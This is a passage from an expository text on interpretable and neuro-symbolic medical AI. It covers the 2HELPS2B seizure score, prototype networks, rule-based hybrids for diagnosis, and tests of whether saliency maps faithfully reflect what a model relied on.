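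Whether the asthma graph is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the usual care. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. The strongest argument against relying on validation alone is that a test on held-out patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test would have had intensive care too.

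### A seizure score for one patient

Hospitals record the electrical activity of the brain with an electroencephalogram (EEG) to detect seizures that cause no visible movement. Continuous recording is expensive, so doctors need to know which patients need longer recording. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) developed a points score for this decision, called 2HELPS2B, in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. An algorithm chose both the findings and the points using 5,427 recordings, and the result looks like something a committee of neurologists might have written.

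The algorithm, RiskSLIM, searches for the points b₁ to bₙ that make the following sum as small as possible:

average prediction error + λ × (number of findings with non-zero points)

The points must be whole numbers between −10 and 10. The constant λ is the penalty for each finding included, so a finding gets into the score only if it reduces the error by more than λ. Struck's team also capped the number of findings at six. A version with 21 variables and fractional weights was slightly more accurate but too complicated to add up by hand.

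| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that resemble the start of a seizure | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure, or a recent suspected one | 1 |

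Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then tested the score on 2,111 other patients at six centres.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of a seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients in the test who had one | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

For example, a 58-year-old man is confused after bleeding in the brain. In the first hour, his EEG shows sharp discharges on the left side that repeat once a second (one point), fast activity on top of them (one point), and isolated spikes elsewhere (one point). He gets no point for frequency, because the discharges are too slow, and none for history, because he has no known seizures. His score of 3 corresponds to a 50 percent risk, and at least 24 hours of monitoring is recommended for any score of 2 or more.

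A second neurologist looks at the recording and argues that the isolated spikes come from a twitching muscle. Without the spikes, the score is 2 and the predicted risk is 27 percent, but the recommendation stays the same, so the two doctors don't have to settle the question that night. Then the man's wife arrives and mentions that he had a seizure last year, which adds a point whichever doctor is right.

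This one table meets most of the doctor's six needs. She can see what drove the score, check each finding against the recording, work out what would change the result, correct a mistake and copy the sum into her notes. She still needs testing to learn where the model fails, and the details of the tests matter. The table's percentages come from scores based on the whole recording. Among patients who scored 2 or more in the first hour and had not yet had a seizure, 26.6 percent went on to have one, so 50 percent may be too high for this man.

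Other hospitals have since extended the use of the score. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it in Taiwan to routine recordings, most only 20 to 30 minutes long. Seizures occurred within a day after 12 percent of the recordings that scored 1 and after all of those that scored 4 or more, though there were only five of these. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a project that put the score in EEG reports to help decide how long to monitor patients.

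2HELPS2B is easy to read partly because a trained specialist does the hardest work, recognising patterns in the traces, before anyone adds up the points. A model that reads scans would have to recognise the patterns itself, and that step is difficult to make readable.

### Prototype networks

Rudin's answer for images is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of old ones. She reasons that when experts explain how they classify a picture, they point to parts of it and say what those parts resemble. A prototype network works in four steps:

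1. An ordinary deep network turns the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers.
2. During training, an extra layer selects parts of the training images as prototypes for each category, such as the head of a typical blue jay.
3. For a new image, the network calculates how closely some part of it matches each prototype.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each category. The highest total decides the answer.

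In Rudin's example, the network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to those of sparrows in the training pictures. Her group later built a version for breast masses on mammograms. Such a system might show a radiologist that the edge of a new mass matches the spiky edge of an earlier cancer, and give the similarity score and its weight. Rudin emphasises that the model calculates its answer from these comparisons, rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation.

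That is true of the fourth step but misleading about the third. The network measures similarity between unreadable lists of numbers that the deep network produced in the first step. The radiologist sees two spiky edges and assumes that the network matched the spikes, but it may have matched the brightness of the tissue or the grain of the scanner instead. The marked area may also be too small, because each cell in the last layers of a deep network draws on a much wider region of the image.

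A prototype network is therefore not an interpretable model in the strict sense, because the steps that produce its similarity scores are a black box and only the steps after them can be read. It is still an improvement on a heat map, because it provides a specific claim that a developer can test, for example by smoothing the spikes in the image and checking whether the similarity falls. A radiologist can't do this while reading a scan. Trials, such as one with sonographers, can test whether the comparisons help clinicians anyway.

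### What a readable model can still hide

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity is a problem because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He compares post-hoc explanation, trust in reliable processes and interpretable design, and finds interpretable design the most promising. However, a simple model can still fail to serve these two purposes.

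An additive model can lead to bad decisions if clinicians mistake its weights for causes. Caruana and colleagues also built one that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a 93 percent risk, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including prednisone, several cancer drugs and ondansetron, which treats nausea. Together they multiplied the odds of readmission by more than four. A doctor who took these drugs for causes might stop the ondansetron, which would leave the patient nauseated and no less ill. The drugs raise the predicted risk because they indicate a cancer that is responding poorly to treatment. Caruana and colleagues state that the model is not causal and that experts have to work out the causes themselves. MYCIN's users had the same difficulty with the tetracycline rule, but the experts who wrote that rule knew the reason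 for it. An additive model's weights are learned from data, so there may be no expert who knows the reasons behind them.

Size is another difficulty, because the readmission model has 4,456 terms. Each is a readable graph, and Caruana and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient, but no doctor will check them all. Rudin herself cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The 2HELPS2B score is easily short enough for that, but doctors can read the readmission model only piece by piece.

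Correlated variables can also hide a fault in a model that is small enough to read. The asthma error was easy to see because it appeared in a single graph. If the data had also included inhaler use, past breathing tests, past steroid treatment, allergies and visits to a lung clinic, the model could have spread the same effect across asthma and these five variables at −0.1 points each. A reviewer would probably pass over six small numbers, though together they would nearly halve the predicted odds of death for a patient with asthma. If she noticed and deleted the asthma graph, five-sixths of the error would remain.

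The Rashomon set makes this more likely. If many models fit the data equally well, some will put the whole effect on asthma and others will spread it across related variables, and nothing in the training procedure favors the version in which a doctor would spot the mistake. A preference for few variables helps because it tends to concentrate the effect in one variable, but that variable might be the inhaler, which looks less suspicious.

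An expert can correct the fault by redrawing the asthma graph to show a higher risk, but neither the model nor its data shows how much higher the risk should be. She would need to know how pneumonia patients with asthma fare when doctors send them home, and hospitals have few such cases because they have good reason to admit these patients.

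## The case for joining neural networks to symbolic rules

With the 2HELPS2B score, a neurologist interprets the EEG and then adds up the points. Supporters of hybrid (neuro-symbolic) models want a neural network to interpret scans and free text, and explicit rules to draw a conclusion from the findings. Doctors could then inspect how the rules led from findings to conclusion, as they could with MYCIN, but without having to type in the findings.

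### The safety case

In the white paper *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues (March 2026) argue that neural networks and symbolic systems have opposite weaknesses. Neural networks learn from raw data but don't explain their predictions, and nobody can verify how they will perform in a new setting. Symbolic systems are transparent and verifiable but hard to build and maintain, and they handle images and free text poorly.

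The white paper's example concerns pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A network examines the chest X-ray, and a rule connects the findings to the diagnosis:

*enlarged heart AND obscured diaphragm → pleural effusion*

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues expect such a rule to let experts check whether a model's good performance has a sound medical basis, and to give clinicians a way to intervene. They think it may also allow guarantees about safety.

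Clinicians can inspect the rules before a hospital starts using the system. A radiologist who read this rule would probably object that it misses effusions in people with normal hearts. An enlarged heart suggests heart failure, a common cause of effusion, but cancer and pneumonia can cause effusions without enlarging the heart. With a black-box model, she would find such a gap only by testing the model on those patients.

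The simplest guarantee is a hard limit, such as a maximum dose. Suppose a hospital limits each dose of paracetamol for a child to 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If software applies that rule last, it will never recommend more than 150 milligrams per dose for a child recorded as weighing 10 kilograms, whatever the network proposes. Training can make a network's errors rare but can't rule them out. In a survey of auditing methods, Guo, Li and colleagues similarly argue that symbolic components can formally enforce rules. They add that current standards mostly check the process behind a system rather than whether its individual decisions are correct.

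Rules are also easier to update than networks. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A programmer could update a rule to match in a minute, while a network trained on the old definition would need new labels and more training. But changing the rule is enough only if the new guideline uses findings that the network already reports. If a guideline for effusion added a blunted angle at the base of the lung as a criterion, someone would have to label X-rays for that finding and train the network to detect it.

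Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge serious obstacles. Hybrid systems are more complicated than either of their parts. Developers usually build each one for a single purpose, which makes it hard to move to another hospital. Medical knowledge is also incomplete, and a system can't use a fact missing from its knowledge base to explain a conclusion. They warn that without better tools, the approach could remain "a research curiosity rather than a clinical utility".

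They also acknowledge that researchers don't agree on what counts as neuro-symbolic. Some would include a language model that looks up facts in a medical database, and others would not. The label is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has the advantages above. Those advantages depend on where its rules or medical knowledge enter the calculation.

### Networks that name findings and rules that decide

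A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. First, a neural network gives the image a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a fixed list, such as "enlarged heart". The second stage computes the diagnosis from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum, though it can use a set of rules instead.

To train such a model, developers need images on which experts have marked the concepts as well as the diagnosis. They can train the two stages one after the other, or train both at once by minimising a combined error:

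error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the concepts

The constant λ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the diagnosis.

Suppose the network gives "enlarged heart" a score of 0.9 and "obscured diaphragm" a score of 0.8. Ordinary logic only handles statements that are true or false, so the rule needs a version of "and" that works with scores in between. Product logic multiplies the two scores, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for effusion. If every score is 0 or 1, the result is the same as in ordinary logic.

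The radiologist looks at the X-ray and decides that the diaphragm is clear and that the network mistook a skin fold for fluid. She changes the second score to 0, and the effusion score becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0. If she had confirmed the finding by entering 1, the effusion score would have been 0.9. Either way, the software recalculates immediately without retraining. This comes much closer to meeting the fifth of the clinicians' six needs, correcting the model, than a button that dismisses an alert. But it corrects only this X-ray, and the network may well make the same mistake with the next skin fold.

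Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeRD* that checking every concept is a burden. On the two skin datasets they used, a concept bottleneck model scores 28 or 32 concepts per image, while their own system mentions about six.

To build NeRD, researchers used an existing method, LogicCBM, to find rules that link pairs of concepts to a diagnosis, for example one concept present and another absent. For each training image, they selected the rules for the correct diagnosis whose conditions the image met. They removed the redundant parts and used a fixed template to turn the rest into a short written rationale. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts images, to write such rationales. When NeRD examines a new mole, the language model writes a few findings and then a diagnosis in the style of its training examples, without applying any rules.

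Yang and colleagues tested how well the system recognised melanoma in 395 images from Derm7pt and distinguished malignant from benign lesions in 644 images from Fitzpatrick17k.

| Model | Derm7pt: diagnoses correct | Derm7pt: concepts correct | Fitzpatrick17k: diagnoses correct | Fitzpatrick17k: concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 81.8% | – | 88.0% | – |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained in turn | 79.0% | 78.8% | 76.9% | 91.6% |
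| Concept bottleneck, stages trained together | 79.5% | 75.0% | 88.4% | 79.7% |
| NeRD | 80.8% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 94.1% |

NeRD's concept figures cover only the concepts it mentions in its output, so they are not directly comparable with figures for models that score every concept. On Fitzpatrick17k, training both stages of the bottleneck model together made its diagnoses much more accurate but its concepts much less accurate. This may be a sign of concept leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

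Dermatology-trained experts also judged the rationales, with three experts for Derm7pt and two for Fitzpatrick17k. They read the text without the image and estimated how likely the lesion was to be malignant. They earned 2 points for a confident correct answer and lost 2 for a confident wrong one. NeRD's rationales averaged 1.17 and 0.94 points on the two datasets, compared with 0.67 and 0.81 for texts that listed every concept. But these rationales came from training cases, and their rules had been selected using the correct diagnosis, so the scores are weak evidence about the text NeRD writes for a new patient.

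The most useful experiment simulated corrections on Derm7pt. The researchers took images for which a model had got both the diagnosis and at least one concept wrong, replaced the wrong concepts with the dataset's annotations, and reran the last step. The bottleneck model's 82 images needed an average of 6.56 corrections each, and its overall accuracy rose from 79.0 to 83.0 percent. NeRD's 73 images needed an average of 2.26, and its overall accuracy rose from 80.8 to 85.8 percent.

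These gains correspond to 16 and 20 images. Correcting the findings therefore fixed only about a fifth of the bottleneck model's misdiagnoses and just over a quarter of NeRD's. In the other cases, either the listed concepts did not contain enough information for the diagnosis or the model combined them badly. NeRD could also fail because its language model receives the corrected text as part of a prompt and can still reach the same diagnosis.

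No clinician took part in this experiment. The researchers knew which diagnoses were wrong and took the correct concepts from the annotations. A dermatologist would have to find the errors herself and might introduce new ones into cases the model had diagnosed correctly.

### Logic that training can adjust

In a logical neural network, the rule itself has adjustable numbers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, give the formula for "x and y":

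x AND y = max(0, min(1, β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y)))

The result starts at β and loses points for each condition that falls short of fully true. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each shortfall costs, and max and min keep the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts β and the weights. "Or" follows from "and", because "x or y" is true unless x and y are both false:

x OR y = 1 − ((1 − x) AND (1 − y))

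If β and both weights are 1, the formula for "and" becomes the Łukasiewicz conjunction. For the effusion rule, it gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with 0.72 from product logic.

If the scores are probabilities and the findings are independent, multiplying the scores gives the probability that both findings are present. The findings probably aren't independent, because heart failure can cause both. Without assuming independence, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, and the Łukasiewicz conjunction gives the lowest value in that range.

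Learned weights can change the effect of a clinician's correction. In the last column of this table, β is still 1, but training has reduced the diaphragm's weight to 0.5.

| Heart and diaphragm scores | Product logic | Unweighted Łukasiewicz | Diaphragm weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8, from the network | 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 and 0, after the radiologist rules out an obscured diaphragm | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
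| 0.9 and 1, after she confirms it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the lower weight, effusion scores 0.4 even though one of the rule's two conditions is false. The screen may still display "enlarged heart AND obscured diaphragm", but the model no longer requires both.

Lu and colleagues list constraints on β and the weights that are meant to prevent this, and together they require each weight in a two-condition rule to be at least 1. But the weights in their diagrams of the trained models range from about 0.5 to 0.87, so either the training relaxed the constraints or the diagrams show rescaled weights. A doctor would need to know which is true before relying on the word "and" in a rule.

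The researchers trained their models to predict diabetes from eight measurements, using a well-known dataset of 768 Pima women, members of a Native American people with a high rate of the disease. They wrote five sets of rules by hand, and the models learned the weights and the threshold for each measurement from the data. The best rule set predicts diabetes if either a woman's family-history score and age are both high, or her glucose, insulin, body mass index, skin thickness, blood pressure and number of pregnancies are all above their thresholds.

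This model had an accuracy of 80.5 percent and an AUC of 0.846, compared with 77.0 percent and 0.834 for a random forest, a black-box model that combines many decision trees. It found 60 percent of the women with diabetes, while another set of rules, which required family history, insulin and age all to be high, found fewer than 4 percent. Training can adjust the numbers in a rule, but it can't correct a rule that requires the wrong combination of findings.

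The logical networks and the other models may not have been tested on the same women. The logical networks' accuracies correspond to whole numbers of women out of 154, the size of the test group, while the other models' accuracies correspond to whole numbers out of all 768. If the test groups did differ, it is unclear how much less accurate the random forest really was. Even at face value, the lead over it is only five or six more correct classifications in a group of 154 women.

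The thresholds are easy to read but hard to interpret medically. In the best model, the threshold is about 38 for glucose two hours after a sugary drink and about 14 for body mass index. A glucose level of 38 would be dangerously low, and doctors diagnose diabetes at 200. Almost every woman in the dataset exceeds both thresholds. Lu and colleagues explain that low thresholds compensate for requiring six conditions at once. This makes sense mathematically, but clinicians should not read "glucose above 38" as a criterion for diabetes. The dataset also contains glucose and blood pressure readings of zero, which presumably stand for missing values.

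### Rules extracted from a trained network

Some hybrids derive rules from the behaviour of a finished black-box model. *ERIC* (2020) introduced such a method for image networks. It assumes that each pattern detector in a layer corresponds to one concept. This is a strong assumption, because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, used ERIC on a network that they had trained to detect effusion, with 400 chest X-rays for training and 80 for validation. The extraction has three steps:

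1. For each X-ray, the software measures how strongly each of the 512 detectors in the last convolutional layer responds, and marks a detector as "on" if its response is above its average across the training images.
2. It trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the pattern of detectors that are on and off.
3. It turns each path through the tree into a rule with at most three conditions.

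The researchers used a second network to locate nine parts of the chest, such as the outline of the heart, and named detectors after the parts they overlapped most often. A name therefore shows a doctor where a detector responds but not what it responds to. Some detectors matched no part of the chest. One extracted rule was that a patient had an effusion if two detectors were off, one for the upper middle of the chest and one that nobody could interpret.

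The first set of rules used five detectors, but an experienced medical professional found no meaningful connection between three of them and effusion. One was the uninterpretable detector, and the other two responded around the right collarbone, far from the bottom of the lungs, where fluid usually collects. Ngan and colleagues suggest that the collarbone may indicate how the patient was positioned for the X-ray. If so, the rules could be relying on a data shortcut, since very ill patients are often X-rayed lying down. The team replaced the three detectors with two that responded near the roots of the lungs, which the expert considered plausible, and later tried a different detector for the heart.

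| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.0% | 97.5% | – |
| Rules as extracted | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Rules after the expert's review | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Reviewed rules with another heart detector | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

The rules lose little accuracy, although their percentages seem to fit the 400 training images better than the 80 that the team held back, so they may do worse on new patients. All three sets of rules give nearly the same answers as the network but for different reasons, so agreement alone can't show which reasons the network uses. Removing the collarbone detectors from the rules doesn't remove them from the network, so the expert's changes affect patients only if the hospital uses the edited rules instead of the original network. Ngan and colleagues have this replacement in mind when they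 describe building an alternative model.

Doctor XAI extracts a rule for one patient at a time. As Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe it, the method explains a network that predicts diagnoses from the codes recorded at earlier hospital visits. It creates imaginary patients with similar histories, runs the network on them and trains a decision tree to imitate the predictions. LIME works similarly, but Doctor XAI uses the ICD-9 classification of diseases to decide which histories are similar. For instance, it might replace one type of heart failure with another.

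In tests on an intensive care database, the classification made the tree imitate the network more closely, with a fidelity of up to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The medical knowledge improves the explanation but does not affect the prediction, so a doctor who disagreed with the extracted rule could edit it without changing the network's answer.

### Language models that extract facts for a rule engine

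Many medical records are free text, which older rule-based programs could not use. In newer hybrids, a language model extracts facts from the text into a fixed format, and a rule engine applies explicit rules to those facts to draw conclusions.

*Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* (2025) describes a system from Bern that sorts reports of prostate cancer scans for research. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, extracts candidate facts, and an expert system checks them against medical rules and assigns the final labels. The researchers tested the system on 206 consecutive reports, extracting 26 items from each. Physicians provided the reference answers, and a blinded adjudicator reviewed the disagreements. PSA in the table stands for prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer.

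| Task | GPT-4 alone | Physicians | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a patient qualifies for a study (F1) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identifying recurrent cancer (F1) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Finding the PSA level | 96.6% | 98.1% | 100% |

The rules helped most with study inclusion, which applies fixed criteria. A current language model would probably do better on its own than GPT-4 did, so the gap may now be smaller. The system also stopped two reports in which the researchers had deliberately left information that could identify the patient, which is the kind of hard limit that supporters of hybrids promise. But the task was easier than diagnosis, because radiologists had already interpreted the scans and written down what they saw.

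Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, try to diagnose disease using rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language. In their example, a 58-year-old smoker has for ten days felt heaviness in his chest when he climbs stairs. His level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is normal. A language model turns the doctor's note into separate facts, and a second pass checks each fact against the note. The software then weights the symptoms and scores the possible diagnoses. It gives 0.72 to stable angina (chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries), 0.18 to pain unrelated to the heart and 0.10 to a heart attack.

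If the cardiologist finds the pain atypical, she can reduce the weight of "heaviness" with one click. The score for angina then falls to 0.55, and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of immediate imaging of the heart's arteries. She can see how her change affected the score and the recommendation. This example is an illustration, and the paper does not report a trial in which cardiologists used the system.

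Its tests compared the system's first-choice diagnosis with that of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that the system also uses to extract symptoms. The hybrid was right more often than GPT-4o on computer-generated patient descriptions (44.8 percent against 39.0 percent) and hospital cases (57.2 percent against 53.3 percent). It was right less often on online consultations (47.0 percent against 49.9 percent), even after the team removed cases it considered unsuitable.

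The evidence about its explanations is weaker. GPT-4o graded them, giving average scores of 3.20 to 3.67 out of 4, and estimated that about 1 percent of the extracted symptoms were wrong. Because GPT-4o had also extracted those symptoms, it may have missed its own errors. The step-by-step proof is also less direct than it looks, because a language model writes it from the facts and rules. Fan and colleagues state that they do not rely on symbolic inference as "the primary decision mechanism".

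A rule engine can also turn a missing fact into a wrong conclusion. One of the paper's rules gives a diagnosis of stable angina if the patient has chest pain on exertion and a risk factor, and the program cannot establish that troponin is raised. If the language model fails to extract a raised troponin from the notes, the program treats it as not raised. The program then diagnoses stable angina, with a valid proof, in a patient who may be having a heart attack.

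Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CPUNeSy* that valid reasoning from a misread fact is as convincing as reasoning that a language model has invented. The paracetamol limit has the same weakness. If a language model reads a child's weight of 22 pounds as 22 kilograms, the rule will allow 330 milligrams instead of 150, and the record will show a correct calculation.

One safeguard is to extract the facts twice and give no answer if the results differ. Li and colleagues tried this on 1,100 medical calculation problems with two language models, Seed and DeepSeek. With Seed, the system answered 78 percent of the problems, and 92.9 percent of those answers were correct. With DeepSeek, it answered 67 percent, and 95.2 percent of those were correct. Calculators don't make arithmetical mistakes, so most of the errors presumably came from values that the language model misread the same way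 twice. When the team sent the unanswered problems to the language model alone, the share of all problems answered correctly rose to about 90 percent with either model, but those answers had not passed the check.

### Medical knowledge as an extra input

In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) add medical knowledge to a model that estimates the risk that an intensive care patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The system starts with 18 variables from the first day, such as age, heart rate and urine output, and adds information from SNOMED CT, a dictionary of clinical terms linked by "is a" relationships. For example, SNOMED CT records that viral pneumonia is a pneumonia and that pneumonia is a lung disease.

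An algorithm converts each term's position in this network of relationships into a list of numbers, so that related terms have similar lists. The software combines the lists for all of a patient's terms into 32 numbers and adds counts of broader categories. These go into an ordinary machine learning model alongside the clinical variables. The team tried several kinds, including a neural network and a set of decision trees.

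The cohort included 13,659 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. The extra information raised the AUC modestly but consistently, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77, on patients from the same hospital who were kept out of training. Part of this improvement could be an artefact if the SNOMED terms came from the hospital's diagnosis codes. Staff assign those codes after discharge, so the model would have had information that no doctor has on the patient's first day.

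To explain a prediction, NEURON calculates SHAP values, and a language model turns them into a paragraph using the patient's notes, SNOMED terms and a collection of medical facts. These paragraphs scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone. They are probably easier to read, but they can't be more faithful than the SHAP values they are based on, and the language model may add medical reasons that played no part in the prediction. Because NEURON doesn't use rules to make its predictions, doctors can't correct it by changing a rule.

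### Which rules are in the path of the decision

A simple way to distinguish these systems is to change a rule, run the same patient's data again and see whether the answer can change. If it can, the rule contributes to the decision. Otherwise, a doctor who edits the rule changes only the explanation, though the rule may still be useful to developers.

| System | What the rules or medical knowledge do | Can changing them change the answer? | Evaluation |
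|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model with rules | Compute the diagnosis from named findings | Yes | Public skin datasets |
| NeRD | Shape the text used for training | Only after retraining | The same datasets, five experts, simulated corrections |
| Logical neural network | Compute the diagnosis from measurements | Yes | One dataset of 768 women |
| ERIC | Imitate the network | Only if the rules replace it | 480 X-rays, review by one medical professional |
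| Doctor XAI | Imitate the network for similar patients | No | Agreement with the network on one database |
| Bern system | Check facts and assign labels | Yes | 206 reports, compared with physicians |
| Prolog system | Score and check diagnoses | Yes, in the worked example | Three datasets, explanations graded by GPT-4o |
| NEURON | Add inputs to the model | There is no decision rule to change | One hospital database |

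The safety case applies fully only where the answer is "yes". A maximum-dose rule doesn't limit the dose if it only describes what a network usually does, and a new guideline has no effect if the network doesn't use it. NeRD is the easiest system to misjudge because its diagnosis comes from a language model, even though its developers used logical rules to build it and its output reads like a chain of reasoning.

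Some evidence suggests that giving rules more control over a model's output improves results. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review of research up to January 2026, found 21 studies of clinical systems that combine language models with rules or structured knowledge. In the 14 studies with numerical comparisons, the median improvement was 9 percent where the symbolic part only enforced an output format, and 40 percent where it could reject an answer or make the language model try again. The stricter systems could take up to 88 seconds to respond and cost up to 100 times as much to run.

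The review rated all 21 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only nine had tested their systems on outside data. The studies also covered different tasks, so the stricter systems may have been tested on easier problems or against weaker alternatives. A fair test would use the same rules, language model and patients, and vary only how much authority the rules have over the model.

A rule used to make the decision still depends on the findings it receives. Suppose the score called "obscured diaphragm" actually responds to signs of a portable X-ray machine, which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand. Many of those patients have effusions, so the rule would often give the right answer for the wrong reason, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. A radiologist could not detect this mistake by reading the rule.

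## Whether after-the-fact explanations report what the model did

A radiologist cannot tell by looking at a heat map whether it shows what the model relied on. Researchers with access to the model can test this in several ways, though an explanation can pass one test and fail another. They can replace the model's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. They can plant a false cue in the training data and see whether the explanation reveals it. They can also delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes.

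### Randomising the model

A network with random weights has learned nothing about pneumonia. If its heat map looks much like the trained network's, neither map can show what the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they took networks trained on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, randomised the weights layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

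Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradient maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a variant that ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the team randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any picture. Such a program would also outline a lung mass, and a radiologist might well find the result convincing.

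The result for integrated gradients, another common method, was mixed. It gives each pixel this value:

value = (pixel − baseline) × average gradient between the baseline and the image

After the team randomised the top layers, the pattern of positive and negative values bore no relation to the original, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. It remained because the first factor in the formula depends only on the picture, not on what the network has learned. The baseline is often a black image, in which case a black pixel gets a value of zero whatever the network. On an X-ray with a black background, every network's map would therefore stay within the patient's body, which looks sensible but reveals nothing about the network.

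Failing a randomisation test does not always show that a saliency method is unreliable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. It trained networks to identify one of two objects in a picture, such as a shape and a digit, so a good map had to highlight the right object. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is reliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

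### Planting a false cue

A more demanding test is to train a model to rely on a cue chosen in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five categories of bone age. For one network, they pasted a hospital tag with the letters MGH onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted the network as having learned this false cue only if adding the tag to X-rays it had placed in other categories changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85 percent of the time. For a comparison network, the answer had to change less than 10 percent of the time.

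The team then made maps of tagged X-rays for both networks and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. SmoothGrad, listed in the table, averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
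| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it, so a developer could not conclude from the highlighting that the network depended on the tag. Guided backpropagation revealed the tag best but also gave the strongest false positives, as one would expect of a method that picks out sharp edges.

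The team also tried a subtler cue, a blurred background, and none of the methods revealed it reliably. Even a visible cue, such as a tag, is easy to miss, because the map for an X-ray without the tag cannot highlight it. In an experiment with 200 people, those who had not been warned about possible false cues did not firmly reject a faulty model, whichever explanation they saw.

Post-hoc explanations can still be useful despite these results. A developer who already suspects the tag can make maps of tagged images, then remove the tag to test the suspicion. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag with fewer false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for tags. As in the COVID-19 audit, a partly faithful map is enough here because the developer checks it before acting on it.

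### Deleting what the map marks

In a deletion test, software removes the region the map ranks most important, then the next, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. Researchers summarise the result as the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, and compare it with the area when regions are deleted in random order. An insertion test does the reverse, starting with an empty or blurred image and restoring the most important regions first.

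The model has never seen a blacked-out patch, so its confidence may fall because the image looks strange, even if the patch contained nothing important. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) measured how much this matters with a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared blackening patches with switching them off inside the network, so that it computed its answer without them. In the table, HiResCAM is a refinement of Grad-CAM, and gradient attention rollout traces how information from each patch passes through the layers.

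| Order of deletion | Area when patches are blackened | Area when patches are switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

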